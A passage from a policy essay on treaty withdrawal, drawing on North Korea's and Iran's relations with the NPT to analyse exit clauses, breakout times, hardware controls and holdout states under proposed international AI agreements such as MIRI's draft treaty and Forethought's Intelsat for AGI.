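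Official statements also conflict on whether North Korea is still a party to the treaty. In 2005 the G8, a group of large industrial countries, called on it to return to "full compliance with the NPT", which implies that it was still bound. But that September, in a joint statement with five other governments, North Korea promised to return to the treaty, as if it had left. The UN still counts 191 parties, a total that is correct only if it includes North Korea. The question has mattered less since 2006, because UN sanctions on North Korea rest on the Security Council's own resolutions and not on the treaty.

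### Attempts to tighten the exit

After 2003, governments and experts proposed many ways to make the next withdrawal harder. France argued that a departing state should return the nuclear material, equipment and technology it had obtained from others as a member, and that the Security Council could forbid it to use them. The European Union wanted such items frozen until the state dismantled or returned them, and wanted everything the state had developed for peaceful purposes to remain under IAEA safeguards permanently. The United States and South Korea proposed that all countries end nuclear cooperation with a state that left.

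A duty to return supplied goods would have had little effect on North Korea. Bunn and Rhinelander note that its plutonium came from a reactor it had copied from a published British design and probably fuelled mostly from its own uranium mines. The Soviet Union had begun training North Korean scientists in the 1950s, three decades before North Korea joined the NPT. Safeguards that continued after withdrawal would also have covered the home-made reactor, but North Korea had already expelled the inspectors who would have applied them.

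Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested that the Security Council should automatically review any withdrawal notice. A panel of senior statesmen appointed by the UN Secretary-General wanted a notice to trigger an immediate inspection. In 2020 Pierre Goldschmidt, who had run the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, proposed that the Council pass a binding resolution before the next case arose. The resolution would treat withdrawal by any state in breach of its safeguards as a threat to peace, give inspectors wider powers, and keep sensitive facilities under safeguards permanently. Agreeing the rules in advance might avoid a repeat of 1993 and 2003, when the permanent members had to agree on a response while one of them was protecting North Korea.

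The main result was Resolution 1887 of September 2009. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It encouraged countries that export nuclear goods to reserve a right to take them back, and urged them to require safeguards that would continue if the buyer left the treaty. Ford points out that none of these measures was binding.

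Ford blames several groups for the lack of progress on tightening exit rules. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey have all raised the possibility of leaving the treaty and have an interest in keeping exit easy. In his view, Russia and China do not mind proliferation that mainly troubles the United States and its allies. Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, think that the nuclear powers have failed to disarm and that tighter rules would lock everyone else into an unfair bargain. Ford is a former American official describing his country's rivals, so his account of their motives needs some caution. But all of these governments gain something from an easy exit, whether or not they plan to use it.

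Ford also sees a principled objection, which is that parties ratified a treaty with an exit right and it would be unfair to change the terms afterwards. He thinks some future withdrawal might be justified, for example if American alliances collapsed and Estonia or Taiwan faced invasion. He argues that the International Court of Justice accepted in 1996 that a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, but the Court said it could not decide that question. His argument that withdrawal could be justified does not depend on the Court's opinion, and he still favours deterring withdrawal in nearly every imaginable case.

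The treaty's parties review it roughly every five years and decide by consensus. The 2005 review conference, the first since North Korea's exit, ended without agreement on any of the withdrawal proposals. The 2026 conference also failed, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Its president, Do Hung Viet, produced four versions of a final document during four weeks of talks in New York. The last version dropped all mention of North Korea and cut a long passage on Iran to a single disputed paragraph. The parties still could not agree, and the United States blamed Iran. Viet never put the text forward for adoption, so the conference changed nothing about withdrawal. The next conference is due in 2031.

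### Iran's threat to leave

Iran has been a party to the treaty since 1970. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing its nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It has since allowed some visits to undamaged sites but none to the bombed ones. Nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported. An agreement to end that war, signed in June, allowed 60 days for negotiating a final settlement, but none was reached in that time.

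On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, which makes action by the Council unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said that the bombing had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible". In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that, according to the IAEA's head, there was no technical reason preventing access.

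Members of Iran's parliament submitted a withdrawal bill to the presiding board in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said at about the same time that the government had not decided whether to withdraw and that its choice would depend on American behaviour. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) also quoted his conditions for ending the war, including the release of frozen Iranian assets and an end to the naval blockade. Iran seems to be using the threat of exit to bargain, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found to be common. But the threat could still be serious, because Iran has more reason to carry it out than most governments that make such threats.

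By 23 November, Iranian lawmakers had prepared several bills on withdrawing from the treaty and were waiting for the leadership to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei said the same day that Iran had not decided whether to withdraw and remained a party committed to its obligations, according to Mamaev's *Иран пока не решил, выходить ли из Договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия* (2026).

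Iran remains a formal member of the treaty but has escaped most of the inspection that is supposed to come with membership, so its membership gives the other parties little reassurance. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Reuters, 19 November) that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The IAEA could not account for Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

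If Iran withdrew, it would have a much stronger legal case than North Korea had. Joyner argued in 2012 that Iran could already leave over sanctions, cyberattacks and the killing of its nuclear scientists. Since then, two nuclear-armed states have bombed facilities under IAEA safeguards. These attacks are an extraordinary event related to the subject of the treaty, even under the stricter test that Bunn and Timerbaev apply. Iran's own breaches would count against it politically, but Article X does not bar a state from leaving because of them.

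### What carries over to AI

North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, just after inspectors asked to see sites it wanted to hide. Under an AI treaty, a government with a secret training run would likewise have a strong reason to announce its withdrawal when inspectors asked to enter the data centre. North Korea did not offer to admit any inspectors during its three months' notice, so an AI treaty would need to state that inspections continue until the last day of the notice period and that refusing them is a breach.

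The Security Council would probably be no more useful against a country leaving an AI monopoly than it was against North Korea. One permanent member was enough to block a firm response to a small, poor country. The United States and China, the two countries most able to leave an AI monopoly and build their own frontier AI, could veto any action against themselves.

The failed attempts to fix the NPT's exit terms also suggest that the founders of an AI treaty should agree on strict terms before it enters into force. After that, members that might want to leave can block any change, and others can fairly object that they agreed to different terms.

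Iran's case shows the risk of using force to enforce a treaty. The strikes damaged its enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. Similarly, an attack on an illegal data centre could destroy the chips while copies of the model's weights survive elsewhere. It would also give the government a good reason to expel inspectors and leave the agreement.

The biggest difference between North Korea's exit and withdrawal from an AI agreement is the time available to respond. Almost four years passed between North Korea's declared exit and its first nuclear test, and the UN Security Council took no action for most of that time. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would need only months to catch up with a paused United States, so diplomacy at the pace of 2003 would be far too slow.

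Supply controls could work better for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, at least at first. North Korea could mine uranium and copy an old reactor, but no country can yet reproduce the supply chain for the best chips. Supply controls would help only against a state that had not already collected enough chips while it was a member.

The NPT survived North Korea's exit partly because the established nuclear powers kept far larger arsenals, which can deter North Korea from using its own. If a member left a joint AI project, the remaining members might be in a similar position, since they would still have the project's models. Under a ban like the one MIRI proposes, they would have no frontier AI to counter a state that left.

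## What a state could take with it when it leaves an AI agreement

A state that left an AI agreement would want to keep its chips and data centres, copies of any model weights it could get, the training methods it had learned, and the people who know how to use them. The remaining members could remove or destroy the hardware and try to keep the weights locked, but they could not take back knowledge or people.

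### Hardware, weights, methods and people

MIRI's draft treaty would make hardware fairly easy to collect from a departing member. Each member would give the treaty's technical body a register of its large chip clusters and update it every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not report chips as scrapped and repair them later.

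Scher and colleagues worry more about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Chips usually go out of date within a few years, but a country that joined, built its own chip industry and then left could supply itself for much longer. The draft therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members but requires the whole Executive Council to consent to each sale of chipmaking equipment. The Council must weigh the risk that the buyer will withdraw. It could also cap chip production to stop members from stockpiling chips before leaving. These rules would also restrict members with no plan to leave.

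Weights are harder to recover because they are a file. Inspectors can watch a government delete a copy, but they cannot prove that no other copy exists. Nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and had openly released many of them. The draft allows people to keep using these models but limits additional training to 10²³ FLOP. A state leaving a ban would therefore have old models that everybody else has too, while a state leaving a monopoly might have a stolen copy of the joint project's best model, which could spare it the whole cost of training.

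Training methods can matter as much as chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Engineers who learn such a method keep that knowledge when their state leaves. MIRI's draft would ban research into more efficient training to try to prevent such discoveries. A joint project could not ban this research because it would exist partly to find better methods, and the engineers sent by member states would learn them.

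Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview such researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. These measures need the cooperation of the researchers' own government, which could stop cooperating when it left the agreement.

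After that, the other members could only try to attract the researchers away. There are precedents from the end of the Cold War. A 1992 American law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states, and an international centre founded in 1994 kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Those scientists' governments had little money to pay them. A government that had just left a treaty to build frontier AI would pay its engineers well and might not let them travel.

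Control over a former member therefore depends mostly on hardware. How much hardware it would need can be worked out roughly.

### How long a breakout would take

Breakout time is how long a state would need, from the decision to do so, to build the forbidden thing. For a training run, the calculation starts with the speed of a chip. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, the figure used in If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's draft on the companion website to a book about superintelligence. Real training runs get less than the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40 per cent use, one chip performs:

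990 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per day

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size above which members would need approval under Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, would therefore take:

10²⁷ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29 million chip-days

The length of the run is the number of chip-days divided by the number of chips. The last column of the table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think other countries could find a data centre of each size.

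| H100 chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP | Chance of finding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years | MIRI's draft leaves clusters this small unmonitored |
| 100 | 290 days | 800 years | Quite difficult below about this size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 80 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days | Easy |

A state probably could not hide enough chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. It might hide a thousand chips, which could exceed MIRI's training limit in a month. That would break the treaty, but the limit is slightly below the compute that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so with 2025 methods the resulting model would be well behind today's best systems.

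Scher and colleagues make assumptions more favourable to the departing state. They suppose that it uses less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and keeps them 50 per cent busy. Sixteen chips would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years instead of five, and 100,000 chips would finish the run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months.

The biggest omission from these estimates is better algorithms. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the 290-day run shrinks to about 97 days after one year and 32 days after two. After eight years, sixteen chips could match the original run in about nine months instead of 5,000 years. This extrapolation is probably too pessimistic, because the trend comes from a period of open, well-funded research and sixteen chips may not have enough memory for a very large model. But MIRI's draft restricts research as well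 as chips because, without the research ban, a cluster too small to need monitoring would eventually become dangerous.

The calculation also doesn't include existing weights. A state that had copied a strong model could train it further instead of starting again, and a thousand H100s could do 10²³ FLOP of additional training in three days. Newer chips are faster.

Other omissions make the estimate too short. Engineers need computing power for experiments before the main run, chips fail, and a state without a suitable data centre has to build one. According to Epoch AI, a research group cited by Finke, the fastest completed frontier data centre took around four months to build, and the fastest planned one with a capacity of a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, would take twelve.

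A state's breakout time depends mainly on what it has when it leaves. With a stolen copy of the best model and enough chips to run it, a state needs almost no time. With 100,000 chips but no model weights, it needs some months. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the treaty scrapped all AI chips and the factories that make them. They decided against scrapping because it would also end the useful work existing AI does, and because they think monitoring can prevent a breakout at lower cost.

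### What MIRI's exit clause would do

Article XV of MIRI's draft gives the treaty unlimited duration. It copies the supreme-interests clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty almost word for word, but drops the requirements that a departing state notify the UN Security Council and explain which extraordinary events made it leave. The state only has to inform the treaty's own technical body.

The notice period is twelve months, four times as long as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the departing state must help the technical body and the members of the Executive Council certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. In particular, it must send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Under the last paragraph, a former member can still face the treaty's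 "protective actions", which can include military force, if credible evidence shows that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Article XV therefore lets a state withdraw formally but not in practice. The departing state would even be worse off than a member, because members may run existing AI models on large clusters under supervision, while a former member would have to give up those clusters. It might still rent monitored chips in member countries, since the draft does not prohibit this.

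These terms fit badly with the clause's stated reason for leaving. The most likely danger to a member's supreme interests is that some other country is secretly building superintelligence. A member that withdrew over this would face that country without any large AI clusters of its own, so no government would do so unless it meant to break the rules on handing over chips.

The draft also has gaps that a determined government could use:

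- The withdrawal right does not depend on certification. A state that refused to hand over its chips would be in breach, but nothing in the text stops its withdrawal from taking effect at the end of the year.
- The draft gives no deadline for removing chips within the year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 chips takes about 290 days, so it would fit inside the notice period. The other members would need to disable the chips in the first weeks.
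- There are no inspections after the year ends. A state certified as having no large clusters in December could start smuggling chips in January.
- The duty to remove hardware expressly covers clusters of more than sixteen H100s. Members promise not to combine smaller sets, but that promise lapses on exit. If a thousand owners in one country each had sixteen chips, the government could gather them into a cluster of 16,000, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to exist, and a broad reading of "ASI-enabling assets", which the state must also surrender, might cover them. (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.)

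Tighter drafting could fix most of these problems, but it would not make a government comply, and that is what troubles Scher and colleagues. They think the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal because one country's exit could start a race, but they call creating them "challenging" in practice and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea. They also found no readily available precedent for the duties they impose on a departing state. If Anyone Builds It has nearly the same exit article. It warns that its drafters are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and it describes many of the treaty's numbers as guesses.

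In the earlier version, an international agency alone would have supervised an exit, under a council of fifteen countries that decided mostly by majority vote. The November 2025 draft adds the members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, as supervisors. If the United States gave notice under this draft, Chinese officials would help oversee the removal or disabling of American data centres, and it is hard to imagine an American president allowing that.

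### Why Finke wants a shorter notice period

Finke recommends four months' notice, a third of MIRI's period, for an agreement between the NATO countries and China. The number is based on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement, previously far behind, has bought enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to train larger models by the time the outsider's data centre opened.

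MIRI's drafters and Finke want the notice period for opposite purposes. MIRI's twelve months give the other members time to take away the departing state's capacity, while Finke's four months are short enough for that state to use its capacity before an outsider overtakes it. Finke's scenario depends on the departing state keeping its chips, which MIRI's draft requires it to surrender.

Four months may not be enough warning for the departing state, which would have to notice the outsider's project at once, decide quickly and then complete its own training run. But the outsider might need a year to build a gigawatt data centre. Finke acknowledges that faster construction would change the calculation, and that the calculation assumes members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power. If they could, there would be little case for a quick exit. Finke would omit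 the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

Finke's agreement also offers a way out without withdrawal. The restrictions last five years, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing them. If the parties cannot agree, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. An unhappy member could therefore wait and refuse to agree, which could end the limits for everyone.

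### What Intelsat allowed

Forethought's plan for an international project includes a draft treaty with no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, such a treaty is presumed not to allow withdrawal. But a member that wanted to leave could point out that Intelsat, the model for the project, was easy to leave, which is one good piece of evidence that the founders had meant to allow withdrawal.

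Intelsat's original agreement of 1964, printed as the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), let any party withdraw on three months' notice without giving a reason. The departing member had to pay what it already owed, plus a share of future costs from contracts signed before it gave notice. If it and Intelsat's governing committee could not agree on that share within three months, the committee set the amount. The largest member could not set it alone, because the decision needed at least 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than that member held. The remaining members then took over the departing member's share of the system.

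The permanent agreement of 1971 kept the three-month notice period and added a penalty for giving notice. A member lost its votes and seats as soon as its notice arrived, according to *Article XVI*, a reproduction of the exit terms by JAXA, Japan's space agency. At least one member, the Republic of China (the government on Taiwan), used the procedure. It gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981).

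Intelsat could offer such easy terms because a departing member took so little with it. The satellites stayed in orbit and kept working for everyone else, and a country that wanted its own system would have had to build and launch it. An AI project's most valuable property is a file that a departing member could copy without anyone noticing a loss, so billing that member for unpaid contributions would not protect the project.

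Intelsat's assembly could treat a member that broke the rules as having withdrawn, which cut the member off from a service it wanted. The same penalty would backfire in an AI monopoly, because expelling a member for an illegal training run would free it from the rule it had broken.

If the founders of Intelsat for AGI added an exit clause, they would need to decide who sets the terms of each exit. Forethought's list of major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, does not include withdrawal. Unless the founders added it to the list, the United States could use its 52 per cent of the votes to decide what every other member pays to leave. The original Intelsat denied its largest member this kind of power.

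### Physical barriers

If a departing state might ignore its legal duties, the other members could try to build the limits into the equipment before anyone leaves. Scher and colleagues mention three such devices in their notes but leave them out of Article XV, and Forethought's plan relies on similar ones:

- *Off-switches held by several states.* The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would shut them down permanently. The kill switches in Forethought's plan are similar.
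- *Licences that lapse.* Manufacturers could build a lock into each new chip that required regular approval from several governments. If a country left, the others would stop approving its chips.
- *Split weights.* It would take two-thirds of the founders to unlock the encrypted models in Forethought's plan.
- *Data centres abroad.* Members could put important facilities in other countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

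Lapsing licences have an advantage over off-switches because a departing state could not keep its chips running by cutting the data cable. An off-switch works only if a signal reaches the chip, whereas a licensed chip stops when no new approval comes.

A departing state could also turn mutual switches against the members that stayed. A government that secretly disabled the foreign switch in its own data centres could leave the agreement and shut down its rival's chips on the same day. That exit would be far more damaging than one without the switches.

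Split weights are well protected in storage, but they have to be readable somewhere for the model to run, and whoever controls those machines has a chance to copy them then.

None of the electronic locks is ready. Scher and colleagues think the owners of today's chips could probably bypass remote controls. They cite a 2024 estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and had seen little progress by late 2025. Fitting them to existing chips might take another year or two. The 2024 estimate is for locks that would resist a government that tampers in secret and fears getting caught. A government that has openly left the agreement has no such fear and can put its best engineers to work on chips in its own buildings for as long as it likes, so the locks would have to be much stronger to stop it.

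Building data centres abroad requires no new technology, but governments may be reluctant to do it. A country that moves its computing power to a neutral host has to trust that host in every future dispute, including those unrelated to the treaty. Finke describes a more favourable scenario in which members hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, but assumes that they will not. Without those keys, Finke thinks, great powers would stay in the agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputation.

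### If the strongest member leaves

The physical barriers would work well against a small member. If New Zealand left the Intelsat for AGI project, it would have one piece of the encrypted models and probably few of the project's chips. The United States would be much harder to stop, because it would host half of the project's computing power and could block any enforcement vote.

Forethought proposes the off-switches and split weights largely to guard against American defection, such as the United States taking over the data centres once the project has created AGI. Its draft treaty requires half of the computing power to be on American territory but includes neither of these safeguards.

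The plan also leaves open whether one leader could use the off-switches alone. If one could, any of nine governments could stop the project by mistake or under pressure, and a hacker would need to fool only one of them. If several leaders had to agree, American troops might reach the switches before they did. The leaders would also have to be willing to disable the most valuable equipment of the country that many of them rely on for defence.

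Lapsing licences might last longer than switches, but Nvidia is an American company and would know a great deal about how the locks worked. Forethought suggests that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build the AI. The first two are American and the third has an American owner, so if the United States could not unlock the project's weights, it could probably get many of the same engineers to train a new model. If the project had a million H100s, the American half could do a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about two months.

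The other founders include four countries that the chip industry depends on, and they could cut off supplies. But an embargo would mostly affect future chips and leave existing ones running for years. The embargo would be a serious penalty if AI progress were gradual, but it would come too late if progress were as fast as in Forethought's scenario of an intelligence explosion. By then, an AGI project might also have produced systems that could help break the locks.

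The locks would probably not keep the United States in the agreement, but they might delay its exit by weeks or months and force it to seize buildings openly. The value of this delay would depend on what the other founders still had. Because the weights are split so that six of the nine founders are enough to unlock a model, the other eight could do so without the United States, which could not do so alone. If they also kept complete encrypted copies, half of the computing power and enough skilled engineers outside American territory, an American exit would create two rival projects of similar size. The United States would then gain much less by leaving, though the world would be back in the race that the monopoly was supposed to prevent.

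## States that never join

A state that left MIRI's agreement would have to cooperate with its former partners for a year and surrender its large chip clusters. A holdout, a state that never joined and does not accept the limits, would have no obligations to the members and would have broken no promise. Inspectors have never counted its chips, but its engineers have also not worked inside a joint project and learned its methods.

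Some outsiders keep to a treaty's limits without joining. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it lets IAEA inspectors into its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests a similar arrangement for AI. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would presumably object if Taiwan signed as a state.

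Other outsiders pose no danger because they lack the means. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* lists five states outside the treaty: North Korea, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear programme, so its absence is not a concern. North Korea joined and then left. India, Israel and Pakistan are the nuclear holdouts.

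### India, Pakistan and Israel

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states. India, Pakistan and Israel would therefore have to give up nuclear weapons to join. India has always objected that the treaty allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to everyone else.

India carried out its first nuclear test in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for what its members sell. From 1992 these rules prohibited most sales to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. The rules made reactors and uranium hard for India to buy, but did not oblige it to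 do anything.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear bombs in May 1998. The UN Security Council condemned the tests and urged both countries to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but imposed no sanctions. The United States did impose sanctions, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear trade, which required an exemption from the suppliers' rules. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008), the members agreed to it by consensus on 6 September 2008. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had undertaken to do:

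- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, and open the civilian ones to the IAEA, with wider access than basic safeguards give
- withhold from countries that lack them the technologies for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium
- match its export controls to the group's, and follow the group's guidelines
- continue its voluntary halt to nuclear tests, and work towards a treaty to end the production of bomb material

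In return, members could sell India nuclear goods for its inspected civilian facilities. India kept its weapons and remained free to produce more bomb material. It also promised to follow the group's guidelines, although the group would only consult it about changes and not give it a vote.

Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of India's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream". Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called the group's exemption for India "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". He warned that imported fuel would free India's scarce uranium for bombs and that Pakistan would respond by building more bombs. He also complained that the text did not specify what would happen if India tested again. Several members tried to fill the gap with their own statements. Japan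 said the "logical consequence" of a test would be to end the trade.

India has not tested a nuclear weapon since the exemption, but it had already gone ten years without a test, so the deal may have made no difference. Kimball's warning about the arsenals seems to have held up better. India and Pakistan had perhaps 60 or 70 warheads each in 2008. The National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026) reports the Stockholm institute's latest estimates of 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. Both arsenals might have grown as much without the exemption.

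Pakistan asked for the same exemption and has not received it. One reason is that Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led its uranium enrichment programme, had sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. China supplies Pakistan with reactors anyway. Israel has had the easiest treatment. Under an informal 1969 understanding, the United States stopped pressing it to join the treaty so long as it neither tested a bomb nor announced that it had one. Israel still does not acknowledge its weapons, but SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that it is believed to be modernising them.

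So a holdout's usefulness to powerful countries mattered at least as much as the danger it posed. An AI treaty that denied supplies to outsiders would face the same pressure. Eventually a supplier would value a military ally or a large customer more than the rule, and the outsider would only have to wait until then to get its supplies.

### The rule of consent

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and Article 35 requires that consent to be express and in writing. A treaty rule can also become customary law, which binds states that never signed the treaty. A state can escape such a rule by objecting consistently while the custom is forming, as a determined AI holdout would.

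Members can still decide whom they trade with. An embargo doesn't need its target's consent, although it may conflict with trade agreements, most of which contain exceptions for national security. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, banned trade in those chemicals with outsiders unless the parties found them to be in full compliance. Every member of the UN eventually joined. Cheap substitutes for the chemicals played a large part in that success, and frontier AI has no such substitute.

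The members would need another legal basis to impose a duty on an outsider. The UN Charter offers three possibilities, each with serious limits.

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the UN to ensure that non-members follow the Charter's principles as far as is necessary for peace. Lawyers disagree about whether this binds non-members or only the UN. The question now matters little in practice because almost every state is a member. Taiwan is the exception that would matter for AI, though most governments do not recognise it as a state.

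The second possibility is a Security Council resolution. UN members agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council can impose rules on them that they rejected in a treaty. It usually does this to deal with one crisis, but Resolution 1540 of April 2004 made a general law. It requires every state to ban terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related exports. India objected to the Council making laws for the whole world. Pakistan, then a Council member, shared the objection but voted in favour. The resolution did not restrict either country's own weapons.

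The Council could use this precedent to make every state ban large private training runs. Ordering states to stop government projects as well would go much further. Any permanent member could veto either resolution, so this route would be useful only against a holdout that no permanent member protects.

### Self-defence before an attack

The third possibility is self-defence, which MIRI's draft relies on. Article 51 of the Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers think a state may also strike first when an attack is about to happen. Their test comes from an American diplomatic letter of the 1840s, written after British forces crossed the border to destroy a rebel supply ship. The need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

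Preventive self-defence goes further, because it uses force against a danger that may develop later. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and called the attack self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. In 2002 the United States argued that states could no longer wait for visible preparations for an attack when terrorists or "rogue" governments might use weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 the UN panel that proposed inspections after withdrawal notices rejected this argument. It accepted force against an imminent attack but wanted states to take more distant threats to the Council. The recent attacks on Iran revived the dispute but did not settle it.

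A training run is hard to fit into any of these rules. It is not an armed attack, and its owner may intend no harm. But if a superintelligence could disable rival states' defences, those states could not wait for an attack before responding. Some lawyers would treat a threat as imminent when the victim has reached its last chance to stop it. That interpretation could cover the final stage of a superintelligence project, if outsiders could recognise that stage. It is much less convincing for a run just above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

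### Forethought's offer to outsiders

Forethought's plan tries to make the limits attractive to countries that do not want to join. A non-member is "in good standing" if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not attacked members, including by cyberattack. Forethought would give such countries:

- 10 per cent of the project's equity, with half divided equally between them and half divided by population
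- the right to buy access to those models that the project makes available, and to trade in products developed by AI
- a promise that members will not use AI to violate any country's sovereignty
- "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", which the draft does not define

Countries that are not in good standing would get none of this and could not take part in any AI-related trade. Chips at least as good as the H100 would go only to members, so even a well-behaved outsider could not easily build its own industry.

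The equity would be worth little per person. Suppose that 180 countries qualified and that India had 18 per cent of their combined population. India would get 5 ÷ 180 ≈ 0.03 per cent of the equity from the half divided equally and 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 per cent from the half divided by population. If the project made a profit of a trillion dollars in a year, India would receive about nine billion, or six dollars a person. Access to the models would probably be worth much more.

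The main safeguard is that declaring a country in or out of good standing is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. The draft does not specify which status is the default. Because the United States can block a two-thirds vote, it can keep any country out if countries start without good standing, or protect a friend that has broken the limit if they start with it. Outsiders would also have no say in changes to the limit, much as India has no vote on the suppliers' guidelines.

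A bigger problem is that an outsider gives up its own frontier AI now, but the promise to respect its sovereignty matters most once the project has superintelligence, when nobody may be able to punish the project for breaking its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading country could reassure others, and one of its options is to write respect for sovereignty into a model's specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Forethought's draft treaty would take a step in that direction by barring the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

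In separate advice to middle powers, Forethought recommends that they keep some leverage, such as factories, chip production and existing nuclear weapons, so that they could insist on a superintelligence that refuses to crush them. Forethought also mentions placing American data centres where others could easily attack them, for example in space. An AI that refused an order to invade would protect outsiders better than a politician's promise. But outsiders would have to know that the finished model followed its specification and that nobody had trained a second model without the restriction, and they would be poorly placed to check either.

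### A coalition of middle powers

Under both Forethought's plan and MIRI's, the strongest countries would set the terms for everyone else. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI proposed the reverse in December 2025. Middle powers, meaning countries with some economic weight but no realistic chance of building superintelligence first, would form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China, leaving the superpowers as the holdouts.

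The drafters argue that middle powers are in a bad position if they do nothing. Each can ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower keeps control of its AI, wins the race and then respects its ally's independence. The drafters call this the "Vassal's Wager".

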